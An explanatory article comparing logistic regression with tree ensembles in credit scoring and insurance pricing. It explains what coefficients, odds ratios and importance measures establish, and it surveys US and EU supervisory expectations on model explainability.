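# Logistic regression and boosted trees in regulated decisions: what coefficients and importance scores establish

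## Which models are being compared, and who needs them explained?

Lenders, insurers and other regulated firms use statistical models to estimate how likely a customer is to default, claim or commit fraud, and use the estimate to decide whether to accept the customer and what to charge. In consumer credit the usual model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant. The main alternatives are ensembles, which combine hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Ensembles usually predict somewhat better, but the weights of a logistic regression fit on one page and anyone can check the sum.

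Logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending, according to Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, 2026). But banks also use tree-based models. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models based on decision trees. At most of the banks in the sample, the new models coexist with older scoring tools (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025), so a bank may well have both kinds to explain.

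### The models

Logistic regression estimates the probability *p* of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is default, which lenders often define as falling 90 days behind on payments within a fixed period. The method does not add up probabilities directly, because a sum could easily pass 100%. It adds up log-odds: the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), which can take any value. A weight in the sum is a coefficient, and a fitting procedure chooses the coefficients from the records of past borrowers. One small model, with round numbers that come from no real lender, will serve as the example throughout:

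log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.9 × missed payments + 0.02 × card utilisation in percent − 0.05 × age of credit file in years

Card utilisation is the balance on the applicant's cards as a share of their limits. Log-odds of *z* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The table shows scores for an applicant whom the lender refuses and for a hypothetical average applicant.

| | Coefficient | Refused applicant | Adds | Average applicant | Adds |
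|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.9 | 1 | +0.9 | 0.3 | +0.27 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 0.02 | 80 | +1.6 | 35 | +0.70 |
| Age of file (years) | −0.05 | 4 | −0.2 | 12 | −0.60 |
| **Log-odds** | | | **−0.7** | | **−2.63** |
| **Probability of default** | | | **33%** | | **6.7%** |

The 6.7% is the prediction for someone with average inputs. It need not equal the average default rate, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

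A scorecard is the same kind of model rewritten as a table of points. The developer divides each input into ranges and assigns each range a number of points, and the applicant's score is the total. Before fitting, the developer usually recodes each range by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the range's share of all good accounts divided by its share of all bad ones. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The data they used for fitting contains 97,982 good accounts and 7,018 bad ones. In their income table, borrowers with monthly incomes of 9,900 or more make up 13.7% of the good accounts and 8.7% of the bad, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.45. For incomes between 2,692 and 4,000, the value is −0.34. A value of zero means that the range carries the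 same risk as the whole population. Some writers put the bad accounts on top of the ratio, which flips every sign. The regression then uses these values in place of the raw incomes, so it can fit a nonlinear relationship between income and risk.

The last step is a change of scale. Poretschkin and Naeven set 20 points equal to a doubling of the odds of repayment. In the scorecard they built by hand, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years gets 8 points, and one with two or more loses 29. Other things equal, this 37-point difference means the second borrower's odds of repayment are lower by a factor of about 3.6. On the same scale, a missed payment in the example model would lower the score by 26 points.

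Choosing the ranges takes a good deal of judgement. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard from data that the US scoring company FICO had released on home-equity credit lines. The task required the default rate to rise or fall steadily with the months since a borrower's last delinquency. It did not do so across the ranges an algorithm proposed, so they merged two of them by hand.

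A weight of evidence does not depend on the rest of the credit file, however well someone draws the ranges. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), 85% utilisation gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent arrears. The regression also uses the other inputs, but it adds their contributions separately.

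A decision tree can treat those two files differently. It is a set of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. For the example's three inputs, the first question might be whether the applicant has missed a payment. If so, the next is whether utilisation is above 60%; if not, it is whether the file is less than three years old. Each applicant ends up in one final group, or leaf, and the prediction is the default rate of the past borrowers in that leaf. In this tree, utilisation affects the prediction only for people who have missed a payment. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction, and the example formula has none. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2022) describes the standard algorithm for growing a tree, which tries every possible split on every input, keeps the one that most improves the fit, and then does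 the same within each of the two resulting groups.

Poretschkin and Naeven write that in a logistic regression the analyst chooses the form of the formula beforehand and the data determine only the coefficients, whereas in a tree the data also determine the structure. A scorecard may not fit clearly into either group. One of the two that Poretschkin and Naeven built took its ranges from a decision tree, so they class the whole scorecard with the trees.

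Single trees are unstable because a modest change in the data can alter the top split and everything below it. A random forest addresses this by averaging the predictions of a few hundred trees, each grown on a different random sample of past borrowers, with only a random handful of inputs available at each split. One of the forests that Bücker and colleagues tuned had 296 trees and chose among three inputs at each split. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through one tree, but following it through all 296, while possible, would hardly help them understand the result.

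Boosted trees also combine many trees, but the algorithm grows them in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it. It starts by giving every past borrower the same prediction, say 6.7%. It then works out each borrower's error, which is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted probability: 0.933 for someone who defaulted, −0.067 for someone who repaid. A small tree sorts the borrowers into groups with similar errors. The algorithm adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running log-odds, recomputes the errors and grows the next tree. After *M* rounds the model is

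log-odds of default = constant + ν × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree *M*)

where ν, the learning rate, is the fraction. So a boosted model is a sum on the log-odds scale, just as a logistic regression is. The difference lies in the terms, because one tree can involve several inputs and one input can turn up in thousands of trees. The boosted model that Bücker and colleagues examined most closely had 10,000. XGBoost and LightGBM, two names that recur in the credit literature, are software packages for building such models.

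Researchers mostly compare such different models by their AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards both reach about 0.85. Some papers instead report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a Gini of 0.70.

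The AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants. Halving every applicant's predicted odds of default would change each probability but leave the AUC the same. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that people with a predicted risk of 33% default a third of the time.

### Explaining the model, the decision or the world

A request to explain a model can concern the whole model or a single decision. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the common terms for these, global and local explainability. In the example, a reader can see from the logistic regression's formula that each missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds for every applicant. A boosted model has no such coefficient to read, so its developers compute summaries, such as a ranking of the inputs by importance. Explaining why one applicant came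 out at 33% requires a point of comparison, such as the average applicant at 6.7%.

A model's formula shows how inputs move its prediction. However readable the formula is, inspecting it cannot settle whether people with missed payments really do default more often, or whether a particular applicant would become a safer risk by paying down a credit card. Those are questions about the world that produced the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a critique of how business researchers use explanation tools, describes the usual mistake, in which researchers present a finding about how inputs move the prediction as a finding about how those inputs relate to the outcome, typically without acknowledging the change.

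Bücker and colleagues give an example in which a lender would lose money by mistaking a fact about its model for advice about lending. Some loans have a second person who is liable for the debt. In past records those loans may show more defaults, because lenders often asked for a second debtor when the first looked weak. A model fitted to such records gives an applicant a better score if the second debtor is removed from the application. That statement describes the model exactly, but it is a bad guide to lending because the bank would have one fewer person to collect from.

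Claims about the world also differ in whether they concern prediction or causes. Sudjianto and Burakov imagine applicants whose default risk is 10% based on everything in their files except card use, and 20% once card use is included. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, which measures how much the card data reveal about default, not what would happen if the applicants changed their balances. This information is enough for a lender that only wants to sort good risks from bad, but someone advising borrowers needs to know about causes.

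### Who asks

Inside the bank, validators, who review models that other people built, have the most questions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the other federal banking agencies in April 2026, describes their work. Validators assess a model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare its outputs with what later happened. They need the expertise to challenge the developers and enough standing to get changes made. For the example model, a validator would ask why an extra year of file age should lower the log-odds by 0.05 whether it is the first year or the thirtieth. Answering that requires an explanation of the whole model. The validator would also check whether about a third of applicants with predictions near 33% defaulted, which requires the repayment records because the formula can't show it.

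The supervisor's examiner, who comes from outside the bank, judges whether the bank understands and controls the models it uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues group regulators with developers and validators as people who mainly need global explanations. Jung and Bracke (2019), on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggest that a regulator may want to know how the model works underneath as well as the key drivers of a decision. An examiner who reviews the letters a bank sends to refused applicants will also need explanations of single decisions. The banks in the ECB's workshops had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice, so an examiner who is told that a model is "explainable" still has to find out which kind of explanation the bank can produce.

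A refused applicant has a narrower claim to an explanation, at least in law. A US lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, and the applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for that decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires that these be the principal reasons and that they accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

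Many applicants would rather know what to change. In the example model, lowering the refused applicant's utilisation from 80% to 35% reduces the log-odds from −0.7 to −1.6 and the predicted risk of default from 33% to 17%. This is only a partial answer, because it shows how the prediction would change. The coefficient of 0.02 does not establish that a person who pays down a card becomes half as likely to default.

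## Why do regulators and compliance teams favour logistic regression?

The main supervisory texts for bank models in the United States and the European Union call for more evidence and closer review as a model becomes more complex. They do not require logistic regression, though bankers often say that regulators do, but it is one of the simplest statistical credit models. A bank may use boosted trees, but its compliance team will have more to prove. Logistic regression also has practical advantages that would appeal to a reviewer even without these rules.

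### What US supervisors ask for

SR 11-7, a letter on model risk, was the standard reference from 2011 to 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. SR 11-7 did not prescribe a type of model, but some of its provisions are easier to meet with a short formula. For example, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a provision that the business staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs make no sense. A loan officer can do that with the three inputs of the example model, but with 10,000 trees the officer may notice an odd output and still struggle to say which assumption produced it.

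When a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners required a judgement on whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see some irony in model-risk guidelines generally. A model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating if the bank uses it for something important, which leads to a more intensive review, and reviewers then ask for the missing explanation.

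On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance cited in the previous section, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It covers both logistic regression and boosted trees, and excludes only generative and agentic AI. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk, but a compliance officer is mistaken to reject boosted trees on the grounds that the guidance forbids them.

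The guidance leans towards simple models. The agencies write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with how many assumptions it needs or how critical they are. The criterion about assumptions can count against a logistic regression, though people who quote the guidance tend to mention only complexity. The example formula is short because it assumes that ten more points of utilisation add 0.2 to the log-odds in every file, an assumption boosted trees don't need. By the agencies' criteria, a logistic regression should be rated low-risk only where its assumptions roughly hold.

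The amount of review also depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A simple scorecard used for a bank's whole card portfolio may need more scrutiny than a boosted model in a small pilot.

Validators also have to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, that means examining the underlying theory. For others, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. This alternative matters for boosted trees because their splits come from a search through the data rather than a theory of why people default. The agencies do not list acceptable measures, so the bank has to argue that its chosen measures show what it claims.

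The OCC's bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinds the 2011 letter, the examiners' handbook on models, and a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, including its appendix on safety and compliance issues. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring to replace the 1997 bulletin. Any bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 or the 1997 bulletin as grounds for keeping logistic regression therefore needs rewriting. In April the OCC said that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, so the position may change again. The withdrawals do not change the law, which still requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons and bans discrimination, whatever model they use.

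### Capital models in Europe

The most detailed European expectations concern the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank calculates this amount from its own estimates of default risk, if its supervisor has approved the model. In June 2024, the large banks that the ECB supervises directly used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure (ECB, 2025).

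The ECB's guide to internal models (ECB, 2026) explains how the ECB applies EU law to these models. The ECB added a section on machine learning in July 2025 and left it unchanged in the June 2026 version. According to a footnote, linear and logistic regression do not count as machine learning in the guide. The ECB reserves the term for complex techniques that are hard to explain and that have many parameters, can represent highly nonlinear relationships or may need large amounts of data. Boosted trees fit this description well.

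A bank that moves a capital model from logistic regression to boosted trees should generally expect the ECB to treat the switch as a material change, which needs approval. The new model is also more likely to be classed as material itself, which brings heavier reporting and validation. Validators must judge whether the complexity is justified and how far the results depend on tuning choices and randomness in training. At least once a year, they must check that the bank's tools for explaining the model are adequate. Everyone who deals with the model, including the management body, needs to know enough about machine learning to do their part.

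The capital rules require risk estimates to be plausible and intuitive. A reviewer can check this for the example formula by reading it. For machine learning, the ECB expects banks to use explanation tools when the relationship between inputs and output is not straightforward. The tools should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions, how it relates to the output, and how much the key inputs contribute to each prediction. The ECB's section on machine learning does not apply to a bank that keeps its logistic regression, but the bank must still validate the model every year and document it well enough for a qualified outsider to rebuild it.

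Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that at least one large bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk. This shows that machine learning isn't banned for this purpose, but one case doesn't show that approval is easy to get.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, consulted the industry on machine learning in capital models. *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) reports that most institutions used variants of regression for these models, and fewer used decision trees, random forests or other machine learning. Machine learning was more common in the models that decide whether to grant credit. The EBA attributes part of this difference to doubts about whether machine learning could comply with the capital rules. Some of the preference for regression therefore came from uncertainty about the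 rules, and the ECB wrote its 2025 section on machine learning partly because the industry had asked for clarification. It is hard to tell from the EBA's evidence how much that section has changed practice, because the evidence predates it and comes from only 14 responses, eight of them from associations.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead starts from a system's purpose, and classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to the EBA, the reasoning in drafts of the Act was that these systems determine access to credit and essential services such as housing and electricity, and could perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A boosted model that screens applicants for consumer loans is therefore high-risk, however well the bank can explain it.

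The same holds for a plain logistic regression only if it counts as an "AI system". In 2022 the Council of the EU narrowed the draft definition, and the EBA read the change as excluding simple models. The final definition refers to a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 name linear and logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside it. But that passage concerns systems that speed up or approximate optimisation, which is an odd description of a credit model, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A bank with a plain regression can therefore reasonably argue, but cannot be certain, that the Act does not cover its model. The argument may be weaker for a scorecard whose ranges came from a decision tree, as in one of Poretschkin and Naeven's.

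None of these duties applies yet. The original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has moved it to 2 December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which lists credit scoring. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amending law, arguing that it made mostly cosmetic changes and bought time. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

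The AI Act may also affect capital models indirectly. The EBA argued that the Act should not apply to these models as such, since they do not decide who gets a loan. But the capital rules' use test requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in its credit approvals, so a bank that changes its lending model to satisfy the Act may have to change its capital model to match.

### The case for accepting less explanation

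Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, think supervisors should consider sometimes accepting models that fall short of their explainability standards. They argue that if a complex model predicts losses much better than a simple one, a bank that may not use it will manage its risks less well. They add that a bank has less reason to develop the better model for managing risk if it can never use that model to calculate its capital.

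Complex models would have to meet many conditions. Developers would first have to justify choosing the complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two on widely differing inputs. A waiver would be available only if the performance gain were large and beyond doubt and the gap in explainability were limited. The model would then need frequent stability tests, some by outsiders, as well as output monitoring, human oversight and an automatic circuit breaker that stops it in extreme conditions. Where such models are used to calculate capital requirements, supervisors could restrict them to certain types of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the requirement they produce.

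Some of these safeguards work less well in lending than elsewhere. A circuit breaker can respond at once to a strange input or a sudden jump in approvals, but it cannot respond to a run of bad loans until the borrowers stop paying, and by then the bank may have lent for a year or more on the faulty scores. However, the hardest cases in the paper are neural networks and large language models, some with billions of parameters. A boosted model with a few dozen inputs is much easier to probe, and a bank that probes it properly may not need a waiver.

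### Insurance rates

In insurance, US state regulators review the rates themselves, and in many lines of business an insurer has to file the model behind its prices. Insurers usually use a generalised linear model, the family that includes logistic regression. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, has drawn up one set of questions for reviewing these models and another for tree-based models. Reviewers can ask for each coefficient in a linear model and its statistical uncertainty, whereas for a tree-based model they ask how many trees there are, how deep they go and which inputs matter most. The existence of a separate set of questions for tree-based models suggests that regulators do not intend to reject every filing that uses them.

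International guidance is similarly permissive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper on AI by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets out several options for insurers. They could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. They could also deploy a complex system with an explanation tool, as long as they recognise the tool's limits. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, they could consider a simpler model.

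In one of the paper's sample explanations, a driver learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The driver cannot work out from the 40% what the premium would have been without an accident. Insurers usually build linear pricing models so that each factor multiplies the price, which lets a reviewer see, for example, that an accident in the past three years raises the premium by a quarter.

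### What a reviewer gains in practice

A short formula is attractive most obviously because a reviewer can recompute any score by hand. Suppose the lender's IT department installs the example model but enters utilisation as a fraction (0.80) instead of a percentage (80). Utilisation then adds 0.016 to the refused applicant's log-odds instead of 1.6, and the predicted risk of default falls from 33% to 9%. Anyone with the formula and a calculator can find the error in minutes.

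The same mistake in a boosted model would send every applicant down the low-utilisation branch of every tree. A reviewer could still catch it by running test cases through both the developer's version and the installed one and comparing the results. An ensemble's scores are therefore reproducible too, but only by software, and a reviewer who found a mismatch would still have to find its cause.

Reviewers can also quickly check the signs of the coefficients. In the example, missed payments and utilisation should raise the risk and file age should lower it, and the coefficients have the expected signs. This check is even easier with scorecards that use weights of evidence. If good accounts are in the numerator of the ratio, a higher value always means a safer range, so every coefficient in a model of default should be negative. If one is positive, the developer re-examines the data.

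An unconstrained boosted model has no single sign to check, because higher utilisation may raise the predicted risk in one part of the data and lower it in another. Developers can impose a monotonic constraint, a training rule that lets the predicted risk move in only one direction as an input rises. This guarantees the direction for every possible applicant, but the developer sets that direction instead of estimating it from the data. In an unconstrained logistic regression, a coefficient can have the wrong sign, which alerts the reviewer to a problem that a constraint would have hidden.

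Fitting software also automatically reports a standard error for each coefficient, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of borrowers to another. Suppose the utilisation coefficient of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.002. A range of two standard errors either side runs from 0.016 to 0.024, so the direction is clear. If the coefficient of 0.9 for missed payments had a standard error of 0.5, the range would run from −0.1 to 1.9. Because that range includes zero, the reviewer would have good reason to ask whether the sample contained enough missed payments. These ranges are reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold.

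The developer has to do more work to get something comparable for an ensemble. One way is to draw a few hundred random samples from the past borrowers, refit the whole model on each, and see how much the prediction for a given applicant varies. This measures the stability of a prediction, which is arguably what the lender cares about most. It does not produce a coefficient and standard error for each input, because the ensemble has no coefficients.

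Lenders refit their models as new repayment records arrive, and someone then has to explain what changed. If refitting raises the utilisation coefficient from 0.020 to 0.022 and the other coefficients stay the same, the refused applicant's log-odds rise by 0.16 and their predicted risk rises from 33% to 37%. The reviewer can trace the whole difference to one coefficient. When two inputs carry much the same information, however, their coefficients can change a lot between fits while the predictions barely change.

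Logistic regression also ordinarily has a single best set of coefficients for a given dataset, whatever order the records come in. The ECB points out that the results of random forests and boosting depend on that order. It wants banks to store the random seeds (the starting numbers for any chance element in training) and, in some cases, the exact order of the records. A bank that does so can reproduce this year's ensemble exactly, but next year's may still contain quite different trees. With either kind of model, the bank can score the same applicants with the old and new versions and look for large changes in the scores. It has to look for such changes in capital models anyway, because a significant change in how the model ranks borrowers counts as material.

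Finally, a logistic regression makes a good benchmark for a more complex model. The ECB expects banks to weigh added complexity against improved performance, which is hard to do without a simple model for comparison. The developer fits both models to the same past borrowers and tests them on later ones. Developers usually report the average difference in accuracy, but the applicants on whom the models disagree are often more informative.

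The example formula gives a 17% risk of default for someone with no missed payments, 80% utilisation and a four-year file. A boosted model might give 9%, because in its trees high utilisation matters mainly after a missed payment. The reviewer can check how many past borrowers with clean records and similar utilisation defaulted. If about 9% did, the interaction between utilisation and missed payments is real, and the developer can either adopt the boosted model or add a term for that interaction to the regression. If about 17% did, the trees have probably fitted noise. This check covers only people the lender accepted in the past, so even close agreement between the models is weak evidence of how either would perform on applicants the lender would have turned away.

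Ensembles can also serve as challengers to a regression. Some respondents to the EBA used or planned to use machine learning to build challengers to their main models, and others used random forests and boosted trees to select the inputs. A boosted challenger can reveal what a regression has missed, though it cannot show whether a simpler model would have done as well. In the EBA's view, a bank may let a challenger retrain itself on new data without triggering the rules on model changes, as long as the approved model stays the same.

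## What does a logistic regression coefficient state, and how firmly do the data fix it?

In the example model's formula, each missed payment adds exactly 0.9 to the log-odds of default. A coefficient of 0.5 or 1.3 might fit the lender's records almost as well, depending on how much the inputs overlap, how the developer chose them and whether the formula has the right shape.

The general form of the model is

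log-odds of default = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

where the *x*'s are the inputs, β₀ is the constant and the other β's are the coefficients. Software usually finds them by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of coefficients, the formula gives each past borrower a predicted probability *p* of default. A borrower who defaulted adds ln *p* to a running total, one who repaid adds ln(1 − *p*), and the software adjusts the coefficients until the total is as high as it can go. A defaulter with a predicted risk of 33% adds −1.10. One with a predicted risk of 6.7% adds −2.70, so unexpected defaults pull hardest on the coefficients.

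When the likelihood is at its maximum, the predicted defaults in the fitting data add up to the actual number. If the model includes a yes-or-no input, such as a past bankruptcy, the totals also match separately for borrowers with and without a bankruptcy. These equalities hold even when the formula describes borrowers badly, so matching the overall default rate in the fitting data is not evidence that the model is good. The fitting procedure doesn't force a match among, say, borrowers who have both two missed payments and a new credit file.

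### Odds and probabilities

The exponential of a coefficient is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the input rises by one unit. For missed payments it is e^0.9, or 2.46. The table shows the result of adding one missed payment for each of the two applicants from the first section.

| | Average applicant | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk now | 6.7% | 33% |
| With one more missed payment | 15.1% | 55% |
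| Odds multiplied by | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Probability multiplied by | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| Rise in probability | 8 points | 22 points |

The odds ratio is the same for both applicants, but the change in probability differs. It would be wrong for either applicant to say that each missed payment makes default "2.46 times as likely", and for anyone whose predicted risk is already above 41%, it would imply a probability of more than 100%. The mistake is common. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, found it in textbooks, and they cite a review of two leading obstetrics journals in which 39 of 151 studies that used odds ratios read them as ratios of probabilities without justification. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of probabilities. For a mortgage borrower with a 1% risk of default, an odds ratio of 2.46 raises the risk to 2.4%.

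Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2018), in *Odds Ratios*, call it a nice feature of logistic regression that the odds ratio for one input is constant for all values of the others, but the model's formula imposes this constancy. The fitted model would show the same odds ratio for missed payments among applicants with little credit history and those with extensive histories, even if missed payments were related to the outcome quite differently in the two groups.

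In *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018), Norton and Dowd generally prefer to report the average change in probability over a group of people instead of the odds ratio. For the two applicants in the table, one more missed payment raises the predicted risk by an average of 15 percentage points. This average is easier to understand than an odds ratio, but it changes whenever the mix of applicants changes, even if the model stays the same.

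The ratio of two coefficients also shows how much change in one input would match or cancel a change in another, whatever the applicant's starting risk. One missed payment adds as much to the log-odds as 45 points of utilisation, and 18 more years of credit history would cancel it. A loan officer may find these comparisons easier to challenge than the coefficients themselves (0.9, 0.02 and −0.05).

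All of this follows arithmetically from the fitted formula, even if the formula describes real borrowers poorly. The interpretation assumes that the other inputs stay fixed, which is sometimes impossible. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that utilisation is the ratio of balance to limit. If a model includes all three, the coefficient of utilisation describes a change in utilisation with balance and limit held constant, which cannot happen for any applicant. Whether a missed payment causes default is a separate question, which the next section covers.

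### Why size does not rank the inputs

If the developer enters utilisation as a fraction instead of a percentage, its coefficient changes from 0.02 to 2.0, but every prediction stays the same. A reader who ranks the inputs by coefficient size would then move utilisation from last to first.

The usual remedy is to standardise the coefficients by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input, which measures how much the input varies among borrowers. If the standard deviations were 0.8 missed payments, 30 points of utilisation and 8 years of file age, the standardised coefficients would be 0.72, 0.60 and −0.40. These no longer depend on the inputs' units, and the coefficient for missed payments is the largest.

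The ranking now depends on who is in the data. Suppose the lender stops accepting people with more than one missed payment, and the standard deviation of missed payments falls to 0.4. The standardised coefficient drops to 0.36, behind file age, although a missed payment still adds 0.9 for anyone who has one. Standardising shrinks the coefficients of rare events most. If 1% of borrowers have been bankrupt, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no input is about 0.1, so even a coefficient of 2.0 shrinks to 0.2, though a bankruptcy may well decide the outcome for the few applicants who have one.

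Some analysts instead divide each coefficient by its standard error and also call the result a standardised coefficient. This measures how clearly the coefficient differs from zero, which is a poor guide to how useful the input is. In *The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) fitted a logistic regression with 19 inputs to the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. The model misclassified 17.4% of patients. Two inputs stood out on this measure, but a regression on those two alone misclassified 22.9%, more than the 20.6% that would be misclassified by predicting that every patient survived.

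Scorecards built on weights of evidence avoid the problem of units, because every input is already on a log-odds scale. If the weights are calculated with good accounts in the numerator, maximum likelihood gives the input in a single-input model of default a coefficient of exactly −1. A coefficient of −0.6 in a larger scorecard means that the input has 60% of the effect it would have alone, because the other inputs carry some of the same information. In the income table from the first section, the top range has a weight of evidence of 0.45, so with this coefficient it would lower the log-odds of default by 0.27.

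The regression can only stretch or shrink the whole set of values for an input. It cannot adjust one income range separately from the others, as it could if each range had its own coefficient. Slides from the software company SAS note that this leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, and that if the weights of evidence rise steadily along an input, the predicted risk moves steadily too. With separate coefficients, the predicted risk might not move steadily.

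Even when inputs are coded as weights of evidence, the size of their coefficients doesn't rank them by influence. An input with a coefficient of −1 and weights from −0.1 to 0.1 can move the log-odds by only 0.2, while one with a coefficient of −0.5 and weights from −2 to 1 can move them by 1.5. The gap between an input's highest and lowest points in the finished scorecard is a better guide, though few applicants may sit at either end.

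### When inputs overlap

Lenders often hold several versions of nearly the same fact. Imagine that the developer replaces utilisation in the example model with two measures, U1 and U2, taken from two credit bureaus whose records almost always agree. The fitted formula might then contain

0.05 × U1 − 0.03 × U2

in place of 0.02 × U. When both bureaus report 80%, the new terms add 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6, exactly as before. If the second bureau reports 81%, they add 1.57, and the refused applicant's predicted risk changes by less than a percentage point. So would 0.01 × U1 + 0.01 × U2 have done, and countless other pairs that sum to 0.02. The data fix the sum well. They contain very little about how to divide it.

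The same expression can be written as 0.02 × U1 + 0.03 × (U1 − U2), where the second term depends only on the gap between the bureaus. Most files have almost no gap from which to estimate that term. A reviewer checking signs would object to the −0.03 in the original form because it seems to mean that heavier card use makes people safer, which it does not.

How the effect is divided between the two coefficients matters for the few applicants whose bureau records disagree. An applicant could match the refused one except for having 80% utilisation at the first bureau and 20% at the second. The formula with coefficients of 0.05 and −0.03 gives this applicant a 75% risk of default, and the one with 0.01 and 0.01 gives 21%. A validator could hardly tell these models apart on ordinary files, where the two records agree.

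The problem does show up in the standard errors. In a linear regression, correlation with the other inputs multiplies the variance of a coefficient by 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of that input's variation that the others can predict. Roughly the same holds for logistic regression. With a correlation of 0.998 between the two bureaus' measures, the variance grows by a factor of about 250 and the standard error by about 16. If the standard error was 0.002 for a single measure of utilisation, it is now about 0.03 for each of the two, and the range of two standard errors either side of each coefficient includes zero. The standard error of their sum stays near 0.002. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time might discard both and lose the whole effect of utilisation. The lender would need about 250 times as many borrowers to estimate each coefficient as precisely as the single one.

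Sudjianto and Burakov describe the limiting case, in which two indicators of the same delinquency are identical. Neither adds information once the other is known, so an analyst who measures what each adds to all the other variables will give both a value of zero, even though the delinquency itself may be highly informative.

Coefficients from a very safe portfolio can also be imprecise, even with tens of thousands of loans. Each borrower's record counts towards the coefficients' precision with a weight of *p*(1 − *p*), the Fisher information weight in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*. This weight is 0.06 for a borrower with a 6.7% probability of default and 0.22 for one with a 33% probability.

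### Penalties

Developers often handle overlapping inputs by adding a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the likelihood total, and the software maximises the result. The sum of squares is 0.0034 for coefficients of 0.05 and −0.03, and 0.0002 for 0.01 and 0.01. Since the two pairs fit almost equally well, ridge strongly favours the equal split, which also happens to be the sensible way to treat the applicant with conflicting bureau records.

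The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values instead. This also rules out 0.05 and −0.03, whose absolute values add up to 0.08. But the penalty is the same for 0.01 with 0.01 as for 0.02 with zero, so tiny differences in fit determine the choice, and the lasso often drops one of the inputs entirely. An input with a zero coefficient may therefore predict default just as well as the one that stayed in. Elastic net combines the two penalties.

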